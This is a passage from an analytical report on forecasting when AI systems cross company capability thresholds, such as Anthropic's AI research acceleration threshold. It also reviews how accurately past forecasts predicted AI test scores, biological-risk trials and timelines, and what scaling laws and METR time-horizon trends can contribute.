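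In July Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet. The April wording required progress to be double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. The July wording also requires it to be double the fastest sustained rate the company observed before AI contributed significantly. For example, capabilities might improve by 10 points a year when they would improve by only 5 without AI and their fastest earlier sustained rate was 10. This counts as doubling under the April wording but not under the July wording, which requires 20 points a year.

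The change makes sense because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI only keeps progress from slowing down, that progress may never run away. But the company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A forecaster who didn't record which version of the threshold they were using would also now be answering a different question.

### A threshold anyone can calculate

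Anterola and colleagues propose a numerical rule for AI research that would apply to every company: a model causes AI progress to be at least five times faster than a baseline for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one number. If a company's new leading model scores C₂ at time t₂, and an earlier leading model scored C₁ at time t₁, the rate of progress is

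r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

The company crosses the threshold when its rate, r, is at least five times the baseline rate, r₀, and the two models are at least three months apart. The baseline must come from a fixed period in the past. If it moved forward each year, a company whose rate doubled annually would always appear to be going at twice the normal speed, even after three years, when its rate would be eight times what it was at the start.

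The factor of five comes from OpenAI's threshold, but it is also linked to Anthropic's. A year at double speed gives one extra year of progress, and so do three months at five times normal speed, which produce 15 months' worth. Anterola and colleagues chose the five-times version as a minimum that all three companies should be able to accept, since reaching it takes a more capable AI.

They applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a 7 April 2026 report. The previous leading model, Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5. The baseline was Anthropic's progress from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 2024 and early 2025.

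| Comparison | Scores | Days | Points per year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (too close together to count) | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Both longer comparisons show a gain of 16 points, so the ratio is 357 ÷ 134, or 2.66. Mythos did not cross the threshold. To reach a ratio of 5, it would have needed a score of about 175 instead of 161.

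The baseline is the weakest part of this calculation because it uses just two models. Anterola and colleagues recommend fitting a trend line to more models, from either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. They also warn that the scores, which they took from the PDF of Anthropic's report, are slightly imprecise. Neither problem is likely to change the result. The ratio would be 3.04 with a baseline gain of 14 points and 2.37 with a gain of 18. Mythos would have crossed the threshold only if the baseline gain had been 8.5 points or less.

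The release date also affects the ratio. If Anthropic had published the same score 60 days later, the ratio would have fallen to 1.84. A company could therefore avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to check when models become available internally.

They acknowledge several other limits. The formula doesn't show whether AI caused the faster progress or the company bought more computing power, though they think rapid progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause. Scores also depend on which tests the index includes and how much computing power a model may use to answer. The rule is also backward-looking, because Mythos could not help create itself and any boost it gave to research would show up only in later models.

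The factor of five is also a weakness, because a company could progress at four times the baseline rate for a whole year, gaining three extra years of progress, without crossing the threshold. The rule is still useful to forecasters because two people with the same scores and dates must get the same answer. But crossing the threshold shows that measured progress has become extremely fast, and progress may become dangerous well before then.

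A ratio of 2.66 is above Anthropic's standard of 2, but it isn't enough to show that the company had crossed its threshold in April. Anthropic's policy also requires that AI be a plausible cause of much of the doubling and that further acceleration seem likely. In its August risk report, the company estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and it was fairly confident that the acceleration in 2025 had causes other than AI.

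### Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

Anthropic's assessment of whether it had met its AI research threshold changed within weeks as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had already missed one in this way, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

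A day earlier, Anthropic had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that it had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report covers a single model, while the other statement is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows Anthropic to declare a crossing if it either observes or expects a doubling.

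Counting expectations makes sense because by the time test scores confirm that progress has doubled, the research behind it is months old, and safeguards that start then may be too late. Betts and colleagues also relied partly on projections in their faster test for 1.5 °C of warming, but they specified how large that part would be. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't specify in its filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

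Outsiders can't fill these gaps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to much of Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in a year (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group*). Yet Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models. The observed data also left room for disagreement. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted August risk report and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

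To predict the date of Anthropic's declaration, an outsider therefore has to estimate both how fast AI will progress and when Anthropic will become sure enough that progress will double. The second estimate depends on how far ahead Anthropic looks when it "expects" a doubling and how probable the doubling must be, neither of which the policy specifies.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the two forecasters from the start each run a company, and their curves now show the chance of an actual doubling of progress. Neither company has seen a doubling by the end of 2027. The confident forecaster then gives a 47% chance of one within two years, and the unsure one gives 33%. If "expect" means at least a 40% chance within two years, only the confident forecaster's company declares a crossing. If the window is eight years instead, both companies do, because the probabilities are 95% and 60%. Progress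 has not yet doubled in either case, and it may never do so.

Incentives can also affect when a company declares that it has crossed this threshold. A company that is selling shares has a legal reason to warn investors of risks early. But crossing the threshold creates work for Anthropic, which could be a reason to declare it later. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats. It must also get an outside review of any risk report on such capable models if the public version is heavily redacted. An outsider forecasting the declaration has to judge which incentive is stronger.

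### What a resolution rule needs

Four reasonable readings of the question "Had Anthropic crossed an AI research threshold by 10 November 2026?" show how much the resolution rule matters.

| What counts as a crossing | Answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic declares that it has met its threshold, on any grounds | Yes |
| Anthropic declares that it has observed the required doubling | No |
| Anthropic's report on its newest model finds that the model meets the threshold | No |
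| Progress is five times the baseline for three months | No for Mythos Preview in April; later models need a new calculation |

A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by deciding five things in advance. The first is whose model counts. If three companies each had an independent 20% chance of crossing a threshold, the chance that at least one would cross it would be 49% (1 − 0.8³). Real companies learn from one another and buy similar chips, so their chances are not independent, but "any company" is still an easier condition to meet than "OpenAI".

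The rule also has to state whether unreleased models count. Counting them gives earlier warning, and the danger may begin before release, but outsiders may not learn of the crossing for months. To allow for this delay, the forecaster can set one deadline for the crossing and a later one for the evidence.

The rule should also specify what counts as evidence, which could be a company's declaration, a test score or an outside evaluation. If declarations count, it should specify whether "we cannot rule it out" is enough, and whether "we expect it" is. Someone must then judge the evidence. The company knows most about its models, but it would be judging its own conduct. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside panel would be more independent, but it would need access to material that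 companies usually redact.

Finally, the rule must name the version of the threshold and keep a copy of its text. One possible rule, which covers all five points, is:

> The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2028, OpenAI has a model, released or internal, that meets the AI research definition in its April 2025 framework. A statement by OpenAI that it believes the model meets the definition is enough, but a statement that it expects a future model to meet it, or cannot rule out that a current one does, is not. If OpenAI has published no finding by 30 June 2029, three outside evaluators, named today, decide the answer by majority vote.

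A forecast tied to one version of a framework can become outdated. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, so by 2028 the company may base its safeguards on a different definition of the threshold. The forecaster would then need to keep the old forecast open so that someone can score it, and make a new one for the threshold that decision makers are using by then.

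## How well have forecasters predicted AI threshold crossings?

AI has usually passed hard tests earlier than forecasters expected, sometimes by several years. Forecasts of what AI lets people do outside a test have included both overestimates and underestimates. Very few forecasts have been about a company's own capability threshold, and OpenAI rewrote the definitions used in the best-documented of these before the forecast deadline.

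### Biology: too late on the test, too high in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Participants were asked when AI would do better than the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting complicated laboratory procedures. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

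The participants also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Anyone who accepted both estimates would have had to raise their estimate of the risk fivefold once o3's result was known.

But after August 2025, the institute asked a later group of 77 forecasters about the same year, using a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and their median was again 0.3%. The two groups may simply have held different views, but experts may also have expected the test to matter more than it seemed to once AI had passed it.

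The second survey's main purpose was to predict the results of a laboratory trial, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in building a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the rest to use mid-2025 AI models as well. Forecasters predicted the share of each group that would complete all three tasks.

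| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the trial can't show whether AI helped a little or not at all. But the forecasts were too high, since the 95% confidence interval for four out of 77 is about 2% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although they knew the most about laboratory work.

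In the same field, forecasts of AI's performance on a written test were at least five years too late, and forecasts of practical success were about five times too high. The trial is closer than the test to OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds, which describe help for people with little training. A forecaster who used the virology test as a stand-in for those thresholds would have expected much more practical help from AI than the trial found.

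### What risk level would OpenAI report?

AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations of AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that asked directly about a company's thresholds. It recruited 421 respondents, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much faster progress than most researchers expect.

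Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results of four forecasting questions about whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a system that had reached a higher risk level before the company added safeguards.

| Risk area | Level asked about | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes |
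| CBRN | High | 30% | Yes, though the organisers first expected no answer |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The CBRN question matters most for safety, since a High score meant that OpenAI should have safeguards in place before releasing the model. It was also the hardest to settle, because OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and changed how it tracked this risk. In May, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) said the question would therefore resolve as ambiguous. Epoch AI's later table lists it as "Yes", because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition by giving people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a CBRN threat.

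Counting the CBRN question as "Yes" gives the median forecasts on the three settled questions a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Leaving that question out gives a much better score of 0.14.

Other forecasters had trouble with the same question. Early in 2025, a copy of it on the forecasting site Metaculus stood at 25%, with only eight people taking part (Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*). Later that year, Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* quoted a 65% forecast for it, although OpenAI had already treated GPT-5 as High. The forecast was probably below 100% more because forecasters were unsure how the question would be resolved than because they had doubts about the model.

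Epoch AI attributes the low CBRN forecast mainly to respondents underestimating how much AI could help non-experts. The laboratory trial is evidence against this explanation, at least for models from mid-2025. Both can be right if OpenAI reports a High score before anyone has shown that novices succeed in practice. Respondents had to predict OpenAI's report, and some expected the company to hold back bad news. They may have given too little weight to the possibility that OpenAI would declare a crossing as a precaution.

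The survey also included questions with numerical answers, and about a third of respondents added an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Value by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
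| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These are good forecasts by the standards of the field. The median forecasts for AI research and mathematics were almost exact, and the one for software repairs was too high. The largest error on a test was for hacking, where some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores. Outside the tests, respondents predicted about half the revenue that the companies earned and three times the actual level of public concern.

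The mathematics median was nearly perfect partly because of timing. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the model's reported score of 24% was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of the following year. Respondents who answered after the announcement forecast slightly too high, and the two groups' errors offset each other in the combined median.

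### Earlier contests

Forecasters had made larger mistakes in a 2021 contest to predict AI scores on four tests, organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. They expected AI to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, by June 2022, but the best model solved about 50%. AI also beat the forecast on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but progress was slower than expected on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

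Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. According to the AI Futures Project, the surprise helped move his median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2060 to about 2050. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Forecasters made the same mistake in the next large contest. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 of the contest's 172 questions that have known answers. Four of the 38 were about AI tests, and the table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

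| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same general progress drives all four outcomes, so they are not four separate failures. But even if they always happened together, the chance of all four could not be higher than that of the least likely one. The superforecasters' figures therefore imply at most a 2.3% chance of what occurred, which is hard to attribute to bad luck.

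The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of CO2 from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram, but it cost $7.50. So their errors on AI don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

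Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group median was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not outperform the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, and this weakens them as evidence about AI.

### The continuing panel

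The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the panel's forecasts fall far short of those of AI company leaders. They also find that disagreement among experts and each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows, contribute about equally to the spread of the forecasts.

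AI nearly reached one of the panel's software forecasts before the survey had closed. METR measures AI by its task time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the AI succeeds at it half the time. LEAP used a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May, expected this figure to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

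Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, had a similar experience. She published new forecasts on 14 January 2026, and in February she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Some well-known forecasts have erred, or seem to have erred, in the other direction. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI taking over coding and then AI research in 2027. Many readers took that year as the date its authors expected, but a scenario gives each event a single date, however likely its authors think other dates are. Lifland told AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that the authors wrote what they thought most likely on the main points and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely.

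Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought AGI would probably come after 2027. The AI Futures Project has published a history of their medians.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

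Several newspapers reported the later figures as a large retreat from 2027. The *Guardian* reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, a reader who mistook 2027 for a median would see a delay of 3.5 years for Kokotajlo and 7.5 for Lifland. Their medians moved by only about 2.5 and 3.5 years, respectively. Some reporters also mistook the default forecast on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's parameters. The group concedes that it had not displayed the medians prominently, which made the mistake easy.

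The forecast dates then started moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland's median moved earlier by a similar amount.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast dates slightly earlier again and put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered. The group graded its own scenario, and the result depends on which measures it included. The scenario scored well on the automation of coding in early 2026 but badly on China, where it had predicted that the government would merge the country's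 AI projects by mid-2026.

*AI 2027* looks somewhat early, but nobody can score its main dates yet. Later forecasts from the same group will be hard to compare with it, because the group decided in 2026 that its forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, while others had not thought much about it. A government slowdown would count against the old forecasts but not the new ones.

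### Anthropic's expectation for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The company gave no probability and no test for deciding whether the forecast had come true.

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, tries to supply both a probability for Anthropic's prediction and a test of whether it failed. Anthropic's phrase "We expect" sounds like a chance above 50%, but elsewhere the company and Amodei used words such as "could", which might mean anything above 25%. Redwood Research settled on about 50%. It proposed counting the prediction as clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to do all or nearly all AI research without human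 help. Redwood Research itself gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

The deadline has not passed. Powerful AI arriving on time would be much stronger evidence for Anthropic's supposed forecast than a miss would be for Redwood Research's. An on-time arrival would have been about eight times as likely under Anthropic's 50% as under Redwood Research's 6% (50 ÷ 6), while a miss would have been only about twice as likely under Redwood Research's forecast as under Anthropic's (94 ÷ 50). A company that gives even odds should be wrong half the time, so one failure is little evidence about whether its probabilities are any good. Redwood Research makes the same point, though it adds that supporters of the prediction should admit the failure and revise their views.

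Amodei also made a prediction with an earlier deadline, that AI would be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Redwood Research concluded that this had not come true, though it noted that the answer depends on which code is counted. Redwood wanted more intermediate predictions like this from Anthropic and had to construct its own. By its reconstruction, for powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, AI would have to make Anthropic's research engineers about five times as fast by September 2026 and replace them by December.

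Redwood Research's views have moved in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the same author expected AI to succeed half the time, by the end of 2026, at some software tasks that take people years, as long as the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas.

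### The same forecasters, a different question

Asking forecasters for exceedance probabilities instead of dates could itself change their forecasts. Researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues put machines that outperform humans at every task 17 years away when asked for years, and 34 years away when asked for probabilities. If we assume that the chance of a crossing is the same every year, we can express the size of this gap in exceedance probabilities.

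| Chance of a crossing within | Researchers asked for years | Researchers asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18% | 10% |
| 17 years | 50% | 29% |
| 34 years | 75% | 50% |

In the earlier cost-loss example, a safeguard was worth building if the chance of a crossing was above 15%. If the safeguard had to protect the company for five years, the first group's answers would justify building it and the second group's would not, although both groups had the same evidence.

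If a survey that had asked respondents to name a year switched to asking for probabilities, its forecasts would probably show a sudden fall in risk. Readers could easily mistake this for good news, just as they could have mistaken WMO's higher estimate of past warming in 2021 for a burst of new warming. Before dropping the old format, the organisers would need to assign respondents at random to one format or the other and measure the difference.

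A third format is to fix the date and ask how capable AI will be, which can lead to a different forecast again. The LEAP experts' forecast of 3.4 hours on METR's measure by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, but when the experts were asked directly when it would do so, their median answer was 2030. The superforecasters' two dates were closer together, with an implied date of about September 2027 and a direct answer of 2028. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they may have thought about the two questions separately.

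Forecasts of the same event for different years can contradict each other. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, updated in June 2026, collects predictions from the sites Metaculus and Manifold. Its AGI forecasts nearly form an exceedance curve, with a 32% chance before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035. But it also gives 80% before 2039 and 78% before 2040. These can't both be right, because anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040. Different people answered each question, and nobody checked that the answers were consistent.

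LEAP's median forecast of 2050 for AGI is conditional on most of its expert panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance implied by a median year gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the forecast does not mean that the experts think AGI is more likely than not by then. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039, compared with the prediction sites' 80%. Part of this gap comes from LEAP's strict definition, under which AI must outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost.

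Researchers can also misread their own questions. One LEAP question asked what share of the panel in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute's report presented the answer as the chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities. If every expert is sure that exactly a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", the answer is 25%, even though none of them thinks a majority will. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake, and a reader's comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges that the institute corrected its report.

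### Wrong dates and wrong probabilities

Grey and Segerie write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". The record supports this for tests, but it is much less clear that forecasters' probabilities were wrong, because a forecaster can miss a date by years and still be well calibrated.

The two invented forecasters from the start of the report both had a median at the end of 2029. If the crossing came at the end of 2027, both medians would be two years late. The unsure forecaster had given a 25% chance of a crossing by then, so one that early would not be very surprising. The confident forecaster had given only 5%, and would have more reason to doubt their forecast. We need to know the probability each forecaster gave to the early years to tell these cases apart.

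The published summary for the virology test gives only median dates, which were far off but don't show how overconfident each expert was. The 2022 tournament does give probabilities, and the superforecasters' were too low. AI Digest's respondents did better. Across all seven numerical questions, about 77% of their intervals contained the outcome, very close to the intended 80%. But the roughly 900 intervals cover only seven outcomes, and a single surprise could make most of the intervals for a question wrong at once.

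The record also over-represents forecasts that put crossings too late, for the same reason that "yes" outcomes settle first in WMO's forecasts. A prediction that AI will pass a test in 2032 is proved wrong as soon as AI passes it earlier, but if AI won't pass it until 2045, the error won't show until 2032 has ended. The laboratory trial and AI Digest's survey avoid this problem because all their questions had a fixed end date, and their forecasts erred in both directions.

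There are too few forecasts of official thresholds to judge their accuracy. AI Digest's three settled risk-level questions all ended in "Yes". If the median forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30% were perfectly calibrated and the events were independent, three "Yes" answers would occur about 12% of the time, which is unusual but not remarkable. The events were probably not independent, because one strong new model can raise several risk levels together, which makes the result less surprising.

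Judging how well forecasters predict threshold crossings takes many forecasts. If someone gives events a 30% chance but they happen half the time, it takes about 44 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. Related thresholds provide far less information. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, ten outcomes are about as informative as two independent ones. Questions can also take years to resolve, even in large tournaments. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that only 69 of the 111 questions commissioned in 2019 had a clear answer by June 2023.

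Forecasters can get more evidence from lower capability thresholds, which AI will cross sooner, but only if the outcome would change someone's mind. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold if AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. Their median estimates were 20.5% and 18%, respectively. Participants would learn little from AI beating researchers at day-long tasks, because many already expected that by 2027.

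People who forecast test results well may not be the ones whose long-range dates deserve trust, either. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo came 41st of more than 400, and his worst result was on the AI research test, where he expected faster progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100.

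## What could replace the climate model in an AI forecast?

No existing model estimates the chance of a dangerous capability from an assumed path of computing power. A forecaster can extend a trend in test results and then judge which result would mean danger. Climate emulators cover every step from emissions to warming, but most of the AI candidates cover only some of the steps from inputs to danger.

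| Candidate | Starts from | Gives |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | model size and training data, which set the computing power needed | training loss |
| Observational scaling laws | general ability on common tests | scores on harder tasks |
| Task time horizon trend | calendar date | length of software task that AI completes half the time |
| Epoch Capabilities Index trend | calendar date | combined score on many tests |
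| AI Futures Project's simulation | computing power, research staff and many judgements | dates for automating AI research |

### Scaling laws and training loss

A language model trains by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Scaling laws are equations that researchers fit to many training runs to show how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation:

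loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The 1.69 is a floor, because even a perfect predictor couldn't always guess the next word.

Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the equation gives a loss of 1.94. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take 100 times the computing power and lower the loss to 1.81. That means the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14% to 16%.

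Scaling laws are the candidate most like a climate model, because they take a physical input, give a numerical output and are based on experiments at many scales. OpenAI used them to accurately predict the final loss of GPT-4 from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

But nobody knows what loss a model must reach before it can guide a novice through making a weapon. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a fall from 1.94 to 1.81 could include a large gain in biology or almost none. The equation also covers only the first stage of training. Companies now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, and from letting models work longer on each answer. The floor is uncertain too. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated it at 1.82 when they refitted the equation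 in 2024, using data recovered from one of the original charts.

### From general ability to particular tasks

Observational scaling laws leave out the loss and work from published test scores. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced them in 2024, using about 100 public models. They found that a few numbers could summarise most of the differences between models' scores on common tests. Within a family of similar models, this general ability rises steadily with the logarithm of computing power. An S-shaped curve then links ability to the score on a harder task:

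task score = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b × ability))

The constants a and b describe how hard the task is and how quickly scores rise once models begin to succeed. Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger models would perform, including GPT-4 on tasks that require a series of actions.

In early 2025 Govind Pimpale and colleagues used a similar two-step method to forecast scores a year ahead. They extended the trend in the ratings chatbots get when people compare their answers, then converted those ratings into task scores. They forecast that the best systems would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, by the start of 2026. The actual figure was 80.9%, so their forecast was off by 6.1 points, almost the same error as AI Digest's respondents made.

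The method works only if some models already succeed at the task occasionally. If every model scores zero, the data fit many different S-curves, some of which start to rise next year and others in a decade. This is likely to be the case for the most dangerous abilities, because no model is likely to have shown them yet.

### The trend in task time horizons

METR's task time horizon needs no data on computing power. METR gives AI systems self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

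chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human expert, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. That is an average over tasks of the same length, and the model's chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

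METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Since then, the estimated speed of progress has depended on which years the trend line covers. The figures for the first three periods come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data as of October 2026.

| Period | Doubling time | 95% interval |
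|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | not given |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | not given |
| Since 2023, October 2026 data | 129 days | 104–158 days |

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. WMO's forecasts jumped similarly when it adopted a new dataset for the preindustrial climate.

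A rough backtest shows how much even a one-year forecast can depend on the choice of trend line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of one hour on METR's newer tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. A doubling time of 196 days, the only well-supported figure when METR first published, would have put the horizon at 3.4 hours by then. The 131-day figure gives 6.2 hours and the 89-day figure gives 14.8 hours. According to Metavert, METR's current estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours. The fastest trend came closest, but METR calculated it from data that included most of that year.

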